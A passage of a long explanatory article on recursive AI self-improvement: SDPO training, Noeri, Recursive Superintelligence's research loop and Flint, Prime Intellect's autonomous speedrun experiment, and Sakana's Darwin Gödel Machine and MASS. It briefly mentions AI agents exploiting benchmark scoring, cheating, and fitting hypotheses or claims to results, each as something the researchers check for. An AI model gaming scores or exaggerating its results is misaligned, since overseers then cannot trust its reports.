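In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes code that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gave the faulty part of the code a probability of 60% before seeing the feedback and 6% after. The credit is log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, so training strongly discourages that part. A token that was 90% likely both times gets log(1), which is zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

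The method doesn't need a larger teacher model. It also requires only modest extra computing, because a model can process an existing answer much faster than it can generate a new one.

#### The results

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and 131 competitive programming problems from 2025. The model solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after training with an improved version of GRPO, and 48.8% after training with SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

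Hübotter and colleagues point out that the small model's 48.8% is higher than the 40.5% that Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model from Anthropic, scored on the public leaderboard. That comparison favours the small model, which had practised on the same problems with feedback from a random half of the tests that later decided its score. The comparison with GRPO is fairer, because the models trained with each method had the same opportunity to practise.

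A company, though, wants a model to practise on the company's own problems. The insurer would be happy with a model that handled baggage claims better than Claude because it had seen thousands of them. The insurer would only need to check that the improvement carried over to new claims.

SDPO can also work without error messages by using a model's correct answers to a question as feedback on its wrong ones. The researchers tested this on four scientific subjects and a tool-use task, with two small models. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO averaged 66.6%. In chemistry, one model reached 80.0% in five hours with SDPO, while neither version of GRPO passed 57.5%. But GRPO scored higher in biology with both models, and in tool use with one.

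Each of these runs took about six hours on four Nvidia GH200 chips, or 24 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, a run would cost $72. A company would also have to pay for engineers, data and the trial runs needed to find good settings, but an ordinary business can afford the computing for a small specialised model.

The models trained with SDPO were also cheaper to run, because their answers were on average less than a third as long as those of models trained with GRPO. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model used 5,549 tokens, repeated the same calculation four times and got the answer wrong, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens. Savings like this could matter as much to a customer as a few points of accuracy.

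#### How much the model teaches itself

SDPO sounds recursive because the teacher is the same model as the student and can improve along with it. The researchers tested how much the teacher's improvement contributes by varying how the teacher changed during training.

| Teacher | Best score on the programming problems |
|---|---|
| Changes fully with the student | 36.1% |
| Stays as it was at the start | 48.8% |
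| Follows the student slowly | 49.3% |
| Mixes the current model with the original | 50.6% |

Letting the teacher improve added at most 1.8 points over keeping it frozen, so nearly all of the gain came from the feedback. When the teacher changed fully with the student, training eventually broke down. This may be because nothing then stopped the two from adjusting to each other's mistakes.

The kind of feedback mattered more. In a shorter run, the model scored 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with its own correct solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. If the same pattern holds for office work, Noeri's customers should save examples of good work as well as complaints about bad work.

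The method also depends on how well the starting model recognises its mistakes. SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with one very small model of 1.5 billion weights. A customer that wanted the cheapest possible model might find it too weak to learn this way.

#### From programming problems to a customer's office

A computer's error message is immediate and almost always accurate, while a customer's complaint may be late, vague or wrong. If a claimant insists that the policy covers a stolen phone when it doesn't, a teacher that treats the complaint as correct will push the model towards approving bad claims. Someone has to filter the feedback first, and how well they do it may matter more than the training method.

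Training can also make a model worse at other things. Hübotter and colleagues gave their models four tests of unrelated abilities, such as following instructions and creative writing. The average score fell from 43.5 to 42.4 after SDPO training and to 41.8 after GRPO. A single loss of 1.1 points is tolerable, but a product that keeps learning would retrain many times, and this experiment doesn't show whether the losses would add up.

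SDPO seems better suited to the scientific work Noeri hopes to do. The company wants its AI to search for new molecules and proteins by forming hypotheses, running experiments and learning from the results. According to Dina, Noeri argues that smaller, specialised models make this kind of search affordable.

The researchers tested a simple version of such a search on very hard programming problems, which the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 tries. The model worked on one problem at a time and updated its weights after each failed attempt. It needed only a third as many attempts to reach the same chance of finding a solution as a model that kept trying without updating.

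This would be even more useful in a laboratory, where an attempt can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. It would also be harder, because a failed program usually produces an error message, but when a protein doesn't work there may be no sign of why.

### Many specialised AIs or a few general ones

Choi and Guestrin argue for many specialised AIs on Noeri's home page, warning that if a few owners controlled one dominant superintelligence, everyone would inherit its blind spots. Kim quotes Choi as saying that AI development technology is concentrated among "a very small number of experts". Choi wants other organisations to be able to build AI suited to their own expertise.

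The founders also worry about companies depending on centralised AI. In an essay that Wheatley quotes, they compare it to a consultant who advises all of a company's competitors, can change the terms at will and can never join the staff. They argue that few companies would build their core operations around such a person. In September, Guestrin told a conference held by Madrona, which later invested in Noeri, that one or two companies can't be allowed to control the future of intelligence.

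The comparison with a consultant is a good argument against closed models, because a vendor can raise its prices or withdraw a model that customers have built their systems around. An insurer that has the weights of its own small model can keep running it on any suitable computer.

But owning a specialised AI doesn't always make a company independent of outside suppliers. Orchestrator-8B called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps on τ²-Bench, so a company that owned it would still rely on OpenAI for much of its capability. Noeri is also an outside supplier, and it can serve a customer's competitors. Customers keep their data and the workflows and models they build, but the software that proposes improvements isn't listed among the things they keep. A customer that stopped paying Noeri might keep its AI but lose the means of improving it.

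The argument about blind spots depends on whether the specialised AIs make different mistakes. For example, suppose two hospitals use AI to read scans, and each AI misses one tumour in 50. If they use the same model, a second opinion won't catch the tumours the first one missed. If the AIs' mistakes are independent, both will miss only one tumour in 2,500. Specialised models built from the same open-weight model would probably fall in between, since they would share most of their early training.

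#### When a better general model arrives

Even a customer convinced by all this might worry that a company could spend months building a specialised AI that beats the best general model, only for a new general model to overtake it without special training. The microbiology project is open to this objection because GPT-5 was more than a year old when Noeri launched, and neither Dina nor Wheatley reports a comparison with anything newer.

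How much this matters depends on how quickly the specialised system pays for itself. Suppose the insurer spent $30,000 on the system that saves it $7,200 a month. It would recover the money in just over four months. If a new general model made the system pointless after six months, the insurer would still be $13,200 ahead, but if that happened after three months, it would have lost $8,400. The monthly saving would also fall, to $3,200, if the large model's price halved and the small one's stayed the same.

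One reply is that Noeri's loop can adopt the new model. The software would test it alongside the other options on the customer's own tasks, then assign it the work it did best for the money. A better general model would then improve the customer's system instead of replacing it.

Experiments by Su and colleagues offer some support, because Orchestrator-8B could work with unfamiliar models without retraining. Given written descriptions of a new group of models that it had never used in training, it scored 73.8 on FRAMES, while the next best manager of the same models scored 63.5. It also had the lowest cost of all those tested. But it scored only 22.0 on HLE, compared with 37.1 with the original group, which included GPT-5, so a good manager can't fully make up for weaker models.

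Changes to weights are harder to carry over to a new model. If the insurer had trained a small model on its claims and a better open-weight model came out, it would have to repeat the training on the new one. The computing might cost little, and SDPO's results suggest that a stronger starting model would benefit more from the training, at least up to 8 billion weights, the largest size the researchers tested. The insurer could reuse its tests and its records of failures and corrections for every new model.

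This reply weakens the case for Noeri in another way. If the records and tests are what last, a customer could keep them, try each new general model itself and stop paying for the loop. Noeri needs every new model to leave something for the loop to improve. A better general model may leave little room for gains in quality, but the savings are likely to last longer. The insurer can save money by sending simple emails to a cheaper model that handles them well enough, as long as the best model costs several times as much.

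## Recursive Superintelligence: AI that runs AI research

Recursive Superintelligence (Recursive) wants to automate AI research and eventually have the automated researcher improve itself, whereas Noeri sells improvements to other companies' AI systems. Recursive launched publicly on 13 May 2026 with $650 million, almost six times what Noeri raised, at a valuation of $4.65 billion. Two venture firms led the round: Greycroft and GV, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Nvidia also invested, as did AMD Ventures, the investment arm of one of Nvidia's main rivals in AI chips.

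The company had no product and, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, had published no concrete technical results. SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) reported just over 25 employees in San Francisco and London, or roughly $25 million raised per employee.

Investors had little else to judge, so they were mostly backing the founders. Richard Socher, the chief executive, was chief scientist at the software company Salesforce and then founded You.com, which makes search tools for AI models. GV lists seven other co-founders, including Tim Rocktäschel, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Jeff Clune, who wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with four people now at Recursive.

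SiliconANGLE reports that the company was founded in early 2026, while a profile on the website NeuronFeed says it was founded in London in late 2025. SiliconANGLE is the stronger source, but both dates could be right if the founders started work before they registered the company.

### Why start with AI research

GV describes the first goal as a system that works on AI with the capability of "50,000 PhDs". Socher hopes to move on to physics, chemistry and pre-clinical biology, the laboratory work done before human trials.

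Amplify Partners, another investor in the company, gives two reasons for this order in *announcing our investment in recursive super intelligence*. It argues that AI is the most approachable problem because "AI is code", and that a system able to invent better algorithms could later invent the ones needed for problems in other sciences.

Speed is a more practical reason. An experiment that trains a small model for five minutes can run 288 times a day on one chip, whereas an experiment on living cells can take weeks. But this speed also makes AI research an unusually easy place to start, so a system that learns by trying thousands of ideas may do poorly in biology, where it could try only a few dozen.

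### How the research loop works

Four weeks after the launch, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) described the company's system and its first results. Given something to improve, the system repeats five steps:

1. Propose an idea.
2. Write the code for it.
3. Run an experiment.
4. Check that any improvement is not luck or a trick that exploits the scoring.
5. Use the result to choose the next experiment.

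It follows many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. Autoresearch, a much simpler program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, shows why this could help. An agent edits one file of training code, trains a small model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the score improved or reverses it if not (*autoresearch*, An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, 2026).

A loop like this can miss changes that only work together. If two edits each make the model slightly worse but together make it much better, Autoresearch would reject each one and never find the pair. Recursive's founders specialise in "open-ended" algorithms, which typically keep a varied collection of attempts, including some that aren't the best, in case they become useful later.

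### Three records in June

Recursive tested the system on three public benchmarks and beat the best previous result on each.

| Test | What it measures | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat autoresearch | How well a small model predicts text after five minutes of training on one chip | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Time needed to train a small model to a set standard | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
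| SOL-ExecBench | How close 235 GPU programs come to the limits of the hardware | 0.699 | 0.754 |

#### NanoChat

Bits per byte measures how surprised a model is by text it has not seen before. A byte is about one character of English, and a model that predicted every byte with certainty would score zero:

bits for one byte = −log₂(probability the model gave to that byte)

The model typically gives the correct next byte a probability of 52.2% at 0.9372 bits and 53.2% at 0.9109 bits. The gain is small, but improvements at this level are hard to find. Recursive also compares training time, which is a more useful measure of the gain's value. The previous best recipe needed about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to reach the quality of Karpathy's original overnight result.

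The previous best came from autoresearch@home, a project where several dozen people and hundreds of their agents work on the problem together. Recursive removed some minor exploits from that group's recipe and averaged the recipe's score over ten runs. The winning recipe combined many changes, and one of the largest gains came from giving the model a richer memory for the text it had just read.

Karpathy's starting code was already well tuned, so Recursive also ran its system from a basic model design with a standard training method. The score improved from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best. However, Recursive points out that the language models inside its system may already have known many of the public techniques.

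#### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. Validation loss is another measure of surprise, and a loss of 3.28 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between about 27 equally likely tokens. Recursive cut the time by 2.2 seconds, or just under 3%.

The size of such a gain depends heavily on the starting point. The system that Si and colleagues built at Stanford raised a model's accuracy on one task from 48.0% to 69.4%, but the baseline was a standard training method. Recursive's baseline was a record that people had been lowering for two years.

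For the same reason, the record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Socher said in a joint announcement published by Amazon (2026) that the system could "outperform years of human optimization". The system did beat the result of those years, but taking 2.2 seconds off a record is much easier than rediscovering everything that went into it. If the system started from the published record, nearly all of that work had already been done.

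#### SOL-ExecBench

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Training and running a large model means executing kernels a huge number of times, so faster ones save money. Recursive's system raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1.0 is an estimate of the best the hardware could do. That closed 18% of the remaining gap.

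This may be the most commercially useful of the three results, because a faster kernel helps any model that performs the same operation on the same type of chip. A training trick that helps a tiny model may not help a large one.

#### Whether the records still stand

These were records as of 11 June 2026, and some have probably been beaten since. Recursive published material from its runs for others to build on, and progress on such leaderboards is quick. On a related version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds, the best result in mid-May was 2,930 steps. By August, someone had submitted a claimed result of 2,600 steps.

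### What 18 other models did with the same kind of problem

In August, the AI company Prime Intellect published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a broader test of automated research. The paper reports 153 runs by agents built on 18 models, all working on the step-counting version of the speedrun. The experiment helps separate what is special about Recursive's system from what a good model can do in ordinary agent software.

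Each agent had eight Nvidia H200 chips, the training code and a rulebook. The agents could change the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's weights at each step) and related settings. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps to reach a loss of 3.28, and the best human recipe took 2,600. The agents had information that a better recipe existed, but no internet access to look it up.

To claim a record, an agent had to run its training recipe eight times from fixed random starting points. The average loss had to be below 3.27859, a threshold that left about a one in a thousand chance of passing by luck. Hundreds of hourly checks found no cheating.

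The table shows some of the best runs. The share of the gap is the steps saved divided by 690, the difference in steps between the starting recipe and the human record.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
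| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

#### Good experimenters with familiar ideas

Almost every model found the same winning ideas, and none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The models differed mainly in how well they ran experiments.

Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad result, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. The stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retested failed ideas after the recipe changed, and one late retest saved 31 steps. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

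Prime Intellect had given the agents an estimate of the random variation between training runs that was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agent measured it independently. In 42, the agent found that even two training runs from the same random starting point gave different results, because the chips don't repeat calculations in exactly the same way. This variation was much smaller than the variation between starting points, so an agent that knew about it could detect smaller improvements by comparing two recipes from the same starting point, without using more compute.

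Kimi K3 built a small simulation to perfect one part of the optimizer. The resulting version came very close to the mathematical ideal, so a system that relied on the simulation would have kept it, but it made the loss slightly worse in real training.

#### Does a better model make a better researcher?

The experiment bears on the weakest step in the "AI is code" argument, the claim that an improved AI will be better at improving AI. Prime Intellect tested two generations of the Kimi model in the same agent software. After 24 hours, Kimi K2.7 had saved 50 steps and its successor K3 had saved 155. Two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps at that point, so the 105-step gap is probably not just variation between runs.

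That supports Recursive's thesis, since general progress in AI seems to carry over to AI research. But Moonshot, not K2.7, built K3. It used people, data and a great many chips, and the comparison doesn't show how much of that work an AI could have done.

Less encouragingly, Fable 5's progress slowed over time. It saved 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days, or about 37 a day. One would expect this slowdown when the researcher stays the same and the easy ideas run out.

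#### The limits of the experiment

Prime Intellect could not afford many long runs. For most models, it started at least three, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising. The final ranking therefore reflects luck as well as skill. Opus 5's 10-step lead over Kimi K3 is too small to mean much, but Fable 5's 194-step lead over Opus 5 is much harder to explain by chance, even though Fable 5's run was longer.

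The agents' lack of internet access also matters. In an earlier experiment in May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both beat the human record at the time, 2,990 steps. In August, GPT-5.5 got no lower than 3,234. The May agents could study other people's submissions and had far more computing time, about 14,000 chip-hours in total. An agent that beats a record with such help may make much less progress without it.

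Prime Intellect was surprised by the lack of new ideas and could not tell whether the cause was the task or the models. A small, heavily studied problem may have few new methods left to find. Prime Intellect was also not strongly convinced that methods from a speedrun would work in training large models. The model in this test has 124 million weights, compared with 40 billion in the first model Recursive released.

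### Flint, the first product

Recursive released that model, Flint, on 21 October 2026. It is a free, open-weight model for writing code on a laptop. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, a small team of people and agents built it from scratch in under four months, and the company's research system, now called the Eureka Machine, helped with nearly every part.

The system worked on Flint's design, its compression and the software that runs it:

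- **Design.** Flint has 40 billion weights but uses only 2.5 billion of them for each token. The search started from a design with 35 billion weights that used 3 billion at a time, and looked for one that would be faster without writing worse code.
- **Compression.** Storing each weight in fewer bits saves memory but can make a model less accurate. The system compressed even the final layer, which engineers usually leave alone, then retrained the compressed model to imitate the original. The result scored within 0.7 points of the original across Recursive's benchmarks.
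- **Kernels.** The system wrote new programs to run Flint on Apple and Nvidia chips. According to Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, Nvidia measured a 55% increase in speed on one of its own machines, with no change to the model.

Constantin also reports that, according to Socher, compression shrank Flint by 71%. At the usual 16 bits per weight, 40 billion weights take up 80 gigabytes. Cutting this by 71% leaves about 23 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good laptop.

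Flint scores higher on coding tests than other models of its type with fewer than 50 billion weights, and runs up to twice as fast as comparable models. These results are better evidence for Recursive's approach than the June records, because Flint had to work as a whole and anyone can download it and check. Benchmark records can come from tricks that are useless elsewhere. It is harder to measure how much the Eureka Machine contributed, because nobody built a version of Flint without it.

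### Has any gain gone back into the system?

The results so far are examples of automated AI research, not recursive self-improvement. Nothing public suggests that the Eureka Machine's discoveries have made it much better at making new ones.

Recursive emphasises that Flint's improvements build on one another, which is true in the narrow sense that their speed gains multiply. Using 2.5 billion weights per token instead of 3 billion could make a model up to 1.2 times as fast, and kernels that add 55% would then make it almost 1.9 times as fast. These gains speed up Flint, but they don't make the system that found them any quicker at finding more.

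An AI research system can use its results to improve itself in at least three ways. The most obvious is to use the new model as the researcher, but Flint is a poor candidate. Recursive advises users to break complex tasks into smaller ones for it and says it may need more guidance than the larger closed models.

Faster kernels are a more realistic route. If they cut the time for each experiment by 10%, the same chips could run 11% more experiments. That would be a true feedback loop, but a weak one unless the kernels kept getting faster.

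The system could also learn from its own history. It already keeps useful findings from earlier experiments and uses them in deciding what to try next, which helps within a project, much as a scientist's notebook does. Recursive could get stronger evidence of such learning by comparing the June and December versions of its system on a new problem.

Recursive presents closing the loop as a goal. It says it is "building a research process that improves with each model it produces" and calls Flint the starting point. People still set the direction. GV wrote in its launch announcement that the system learns to write its own benchmarks, but the June tests all used benchmarks that others had created. *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Socher told a conference in December that people at Recursive define the rewards and the environments in which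 its AI improves.

The evidence therefore supports the first half of the company's thesis, that software can find real improvements in AI that skilled people have missed, at least where experiments are quick and the score is clear. The second half, that these gains will compound into superintelligence, remains a forecast. An optimist could fairly reply that the company is less than a year past its launch, and that a loop of ordinary improvements might be enough. Five independent gains of 1.3 times, for instance, would together make training 3.7 times as efficient. But the improvements would also have to work on large models, and the software would have to keep finding new ones.

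### The $410 million computing agreement

Testing ideas on larger models takes much more computing power. On 28 July, Recursive announced a multi-year, $410 million agreement to run its research system on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The companies also plan to develop infrastructure for automated research.

The announcement doesn't give the length of the agreement, the types of chip or the payment schedule. The full $410 million equals 63% of the money raised in May. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, it would buy about 137 million chip-hours, enough to run 5,200 chips non-stop for three years. Fable 5's run in the Prime Intellect experiment used about 1,670 chip-hours, so the same money would pay for about 80,000 runs of that size.

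Recursive will probably need more money to continue at this rate. Flint is free to download and use. Lichtenberg's article of 7 December still gives the May valuation of $4.65 billion and mentions no newer funding round.

Jason Bennett, who runs AWS's work with startups, said the agreement would turn "months of sequential research into days of parallel discovery". Experiments can run in parallel only if they don't depend on each other's results. Suppose a project consists of 1,000 five-minute experiments, which would take about 83 hours on one chip. If they are independent, 1,000 chips can finish them in five minutes. But if they come in ten rounds of 100, and each round depends on the results of the last, the project takes 50 minutes even with a million chips.

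This dependence was common in the best runs of Prime Intellect's experiment, because the agents kept returning to old ideas in light of new results. Recursive may therefore gain more from using extra chips to run bigger experiments than to run more small ones. A five-minute test can suggest a better way to train a large model, but Recursive would still have to train larger models to find out whether it works.

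## Sakana AI's lab: self-improvement on a small computing budget

Sakana AI is betting that self-improvement doesn't need computing deals as large as Recursive's. In June 2026, the Tokyo company set up an internal research group, the Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, through a reorganisation rather than a funding round. Its announcement mentions no new investors and gives no budget or headcount for the lab.

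David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded Sakana in July 2023. Ha, the chief executive, had led Google Brain's research team in Tokyo, and Jones co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models. The lab works directly with Ha. In September, Jürgen Schmidhuber, who devised the original Gödel machine, joined the company as chief scientific advisor and became involved in the lab, according to Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026).

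Sakana's latest funding round, its Series B in November 2025, raised 20 billion yen, or about $135 million. Sacra's *Sakana AI* gives a post-money valuation of about 400 billion yen ($2.635 billion), so the investors bought roughly 5% of the company. They included the Japanese bank MUFG, Khosla Ventures, In-Q-Tel (which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies) and NEA, which later backed Noeri. Nvidia also owns shares in both Sakana and Noeri. Sacra puts Sakana's total funding at $347 million, but the figure is probably higher now because Citi and Salesforce Ventures have invested since the Series B.

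The lab has to share the $135 million Series B with the rest of the company. eWeek's *Sakana AI Becomes Japan's Most Valuable Unicorn* reports that Sakana planned to spend the money on research, applied AI and possible acquisitions. Sakana also sells AI products to businesses, and in November 2026 it set up a defence subsidiary. The full Series B would cover only a third of Recursive's agreement with AWS.

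### The plan

Sakana argues that self-improvement can be *sample-efficient*, meaning a system can find good improvements in few attempts. If so, its gains could build up on "national, rather than hyperscale, compute budgets". Hyperscale refers to the giant data centres of companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Japan has far less computing power than these companies, and Sakana argues that this will force it to develop methods that other countries can use too.

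The plan has four phases:

1. **Agent-native models.** Sakana builds models designed from the start for agents, not for chat, along with models that simulate the world.
2. **The AI Scientist.** These models carry out research from start to finish.
3. **Recursive self-improvement.** Agents write, test and verify the code of their own underlying models.
4. **Democratised AI.** Countries and institutions without huge data centres build the AI they need.

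Sakana has not followed this order. Its first AI Scientist dates from 2024, but it has yet to release a large language model trained from scratch for agents. The company announced a series of such models, provisionally named Sawara, at a symposium on 26 October (Sakana AI, 2026). The first, a small one, is due in spring 2027 if all goes well. Sakana's current Namazu models are other developers' open-weight models with extra training for Japanese language and business.

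### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known example of the approach is the 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which evolves coding agents that can edit their own code:

1. It starts with an archive containing one simple coding agent.
2. It selects a parent from the archive. High-scoring agents have a better chance, but so do agents with few descendants.
3. The parent examines records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and rewrites its own code.
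4. The DGM tests the new agent on programming tasks.
5. If the new agent still works, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Over many repetitions of this cycle, the agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and began to generate several solutions and choose among them.

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports higher scores on two coding tests. The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, in which agents try to fix real problems in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

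The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. In one version, the agent that wrote the changes never improved, and the results were far worse. This suggests that becoming better programmers made the agents better at improving themselves, which is evidence of recursion. The DGM also did worse without an archive, when it could build only on its latest version.

All of these gains came from the scaffold, while the underlying language model, trained by another company, stayed fixed. Scaffold gains may also apply less broadly than they appear to. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a benchmark of agents that improve language models, cites three studies in which a loop tuned on one set of tasks carried over only partly to new ones.

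Most of the cost of such a search is paying for the model. If each new agent attempts 100 tasks at $2 per task, testing one agent costs $200, and a search that produces 80 agents costs $16,000. A small company can easily afford that, though it would be paying the model's owner for every attempt.

### Fewer attempts do not always mean less computing

Sakana's main evidence for sample efficiency is ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system it released in 2025. A language model writes variations on a program, and the system keeps the ones that score well. It filters out proposals too similar to earlier ones and adjusts how it chooses programs to build on. According to Sakana, ShinkaEvolve solved complex optimisation problems in only 150 samples. It also found a new way to balance the workload within models that, like Recursive's Flint, use only some of their weights for each token.

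The number of samples is only one part of the bill:

total cost = number of samples × (cost of writing a sample + cost of testing it)

If writing and testing a program costs $1, cutting the number of samples from 15,000 to 150 saves $14,850, which hardly matters to a large laboratory. If each sample requires a $100,000 training run, the same cut reduces the bill from $1.5 billion to $15 million. Sample efficiency is therefore most valuable in expensive experiments that a small laboratory would otherwise have to skip. But 150 samples could still use a lot of computing if the system called a large model many times to write each one.

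Sakana's account of another system, ALE-Agent, shows how easy it is to confuse the two. The agent won a programming contest with 804 participants. In its announcement, the lab first credits "massive inference-time scaling" (using a lot of computing while working on a problem), but later says the agent won "not by burning more inference". The computing cost $1,300, according to the Sakana AI blog, which is a lot to spend on one contest, though very little for a research budget.

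#### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist proposes ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. The first version, from 2024, needed code templates written by people, but the second did not. One of the second version's papers passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference. *Nature* published the research behind the system on 26 March 2026.

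*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor. One agent writes down a hypothesis and how to test it, and another runs the experiment. This makes it harder for the system to change the hypothesis to fit the results. Several pairs of agents work in parallel and share their conclusions, and a separate agent checks the finished paper for exaggerated claims.

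In one project, the system developed an optimisation algorithm that matched or beat CMA-ES, a widely used method, on five of seven robot control tasks it had not trained on. In another, researchers used a development version of the system to help write a paper that an artificial life conference accepted. But Lange and colleagues warn that fully autonomous research agents explore a limited range of ideas and tend to settle for small, immediate gains. The runs in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment also relied almost entirely on familiar ideas.

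### A loop that trains its own model

In the months after the lab opened, Sakana researchers moved beyond scaffolds to a loop that also changes a model's weights. They published the method, called MASS, in October with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026). An autumn post on Sakana's blog, "Recursive Self-Improvement through Collective Intelligence", is probably about the same work. MASS builds on the group's July paper on improving the instructions that organise a team of agents.

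MASS uses one model, Qwen3.6-27B, to perform research tasks, judge the results and improve how copies of the model divide the work. In a finance task, for example, one copy might clean the data, another look for trading signals and a third test those signals on past prices.

Each round has two stages. In the first, the model tries a division of labour, compares the result with its best so far, and uses its own feedback to propose a better division. In the second, it performs each task 18 times using the best division it found, ranks the results and trains on the top 15. The researchers remove the instructions for dividing the work from the training examples, so that the model learns to divide the work without them. The improved model then takes over all three roles for the next round.

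This is recursive self-improvement as defined earlier, because the improved model carries out the next round. There is also direct evidence that it became better at doing so. When the researchers gave the original model team instructions written by its successor, it got better results in 64% of comparisons than with instructions it had written itself. The successor's judgement also improved. Its verdicts agreed with those of stronger outside models 91% of the time, up from 73%. Lee and colleagues had trained the successor only on examples of performing tasks, not on writing instructions or judging.

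#### How large the gains were

The researchers ran two rounds, then asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the models' work on three new research tasks.

| Comparison | Share of verdicts for the newer model |
|---|---|
| After one round vs original | 53.9% |
| After two rounds vs after one | 60.8% |
| After two rounds vs original | 69.9% |

The second round seems to have helped more than the first, which would mean that r, the ratio of each gain to the one before, was above 1. But the figures are not very consistent. If the first model beats the original 53.9% of the time and the second beats the first 60.8% of the time, then under the formula used for chess ratings, the second should beat the original about 64% of the time, not 69.9%. That gap of more than five points is larger than the first model's lead over 50%. Three tasks and two rounds are too few to show whether the gains were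 growing.

Results on public benchmarks were mixed. The model's score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 on MLR-Bench, a test of machine learning research, and from 28.7% to 31.8% on ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis in science. Its score on a data science test barely changed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work on a computer's command line, its score fell from 37.3 to 35.2, which could be due to chance. On the four research benchmarks, the model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as many points per token as before.

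The computing budget was small. The first training run took 19 hours on six Nvidia H100 chips, or 114 chip-hours, which comes to $342 at $3 per chip-hour. The full cost was higher, because the model also had to search for good ways to divide the work and generate the training examples.

#### How much comes from using more agents

A team of agents usually uses more computing than one agent, so a fair test must give both the same budget. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai et al., 2026) compared teams against independent copies of the same model that could use the same number of tokens but couldn't talk to each other. This was a separate project that included Noeri's Yejin Choi.

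When every agent had the same information, existing ways of organising a team did no better than a majority vote among the independent copies. Teams did better than the copies when each agent held different facts. With a 27-billion-parameter model, teams whose agents shared their facts scored about a third higher than the independent copies, even when the copies got credit if any one of them was right.

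This is a reason for caution about MASS, whose teams generated about 2.4 times as many tokens as single agents. Outside judges preferred the teams' work 85% of the time. Lee and colleagues also examined ten pairs in which both sides used a similar number of tokens, and the judges still preferred the teams' work in 80% of verdicts. That suggests the extra computing doesn't fully explain the teams' advantage, though ten pairs is a small sample.

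He and colleagues also trained teams on their own work without answer keys. On three benchmarks, each generation beat the last on new problems for four to six generations. Sakana therefore isn't the only group running recursive loops on modest models, and one of Noeri's founders has helped build a loop that ran longer.

### Can a small budget compete?

These experiments show that a recursive loop can run on a small computing budget once a good model exists, but someone still has to pay for that model. MASS began with Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba had trained, and GPT-5.5 wrote the tasks it practised on. Sakana's commercial product Fugu, a model that assigns work to other models, also relies on those models for much of its ability.

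Sakana AI considers it safer to depend on many suppliers than on one. *Sakana Fugu* promises top performance without dependence on a single vendor, and the company has since built a version of Fugu's coordinating model on Google's open-weight Gemma 4. Having several suppliers protects Sakana if one raises its prices or cuts off access. It wouldn't help if all the leading companies kept their best models to themselves, which is one reason to train Sawara.

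Better models also make the loop faster. When Lee and colleagues let a stronger model propose the divisions of labour, it found successful ones much sooner than Qwen did. Qwen eventually found them on 11 of 12 tasks, so its main disadvantage was speed. That matters a great deal if each round of improvement makes the next one easier.

A rival with more computing power can also copy Sakana's methods, several of which are open source. If a laboratory's progress score rose by 10 points each time it ran ten times as many experiments, a method that made each experiment worth ten ordinary ones would add 10 points for Sakana and for any rival that copied it.

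| Laboratory | Experiments | Method | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 | Ordinary | 30 |
| Small | 1,000 | Efficient | 40 |
| Large | 100,000 | Ordinary | 50 |
| Large | 100,000 | Efficient | 60 |

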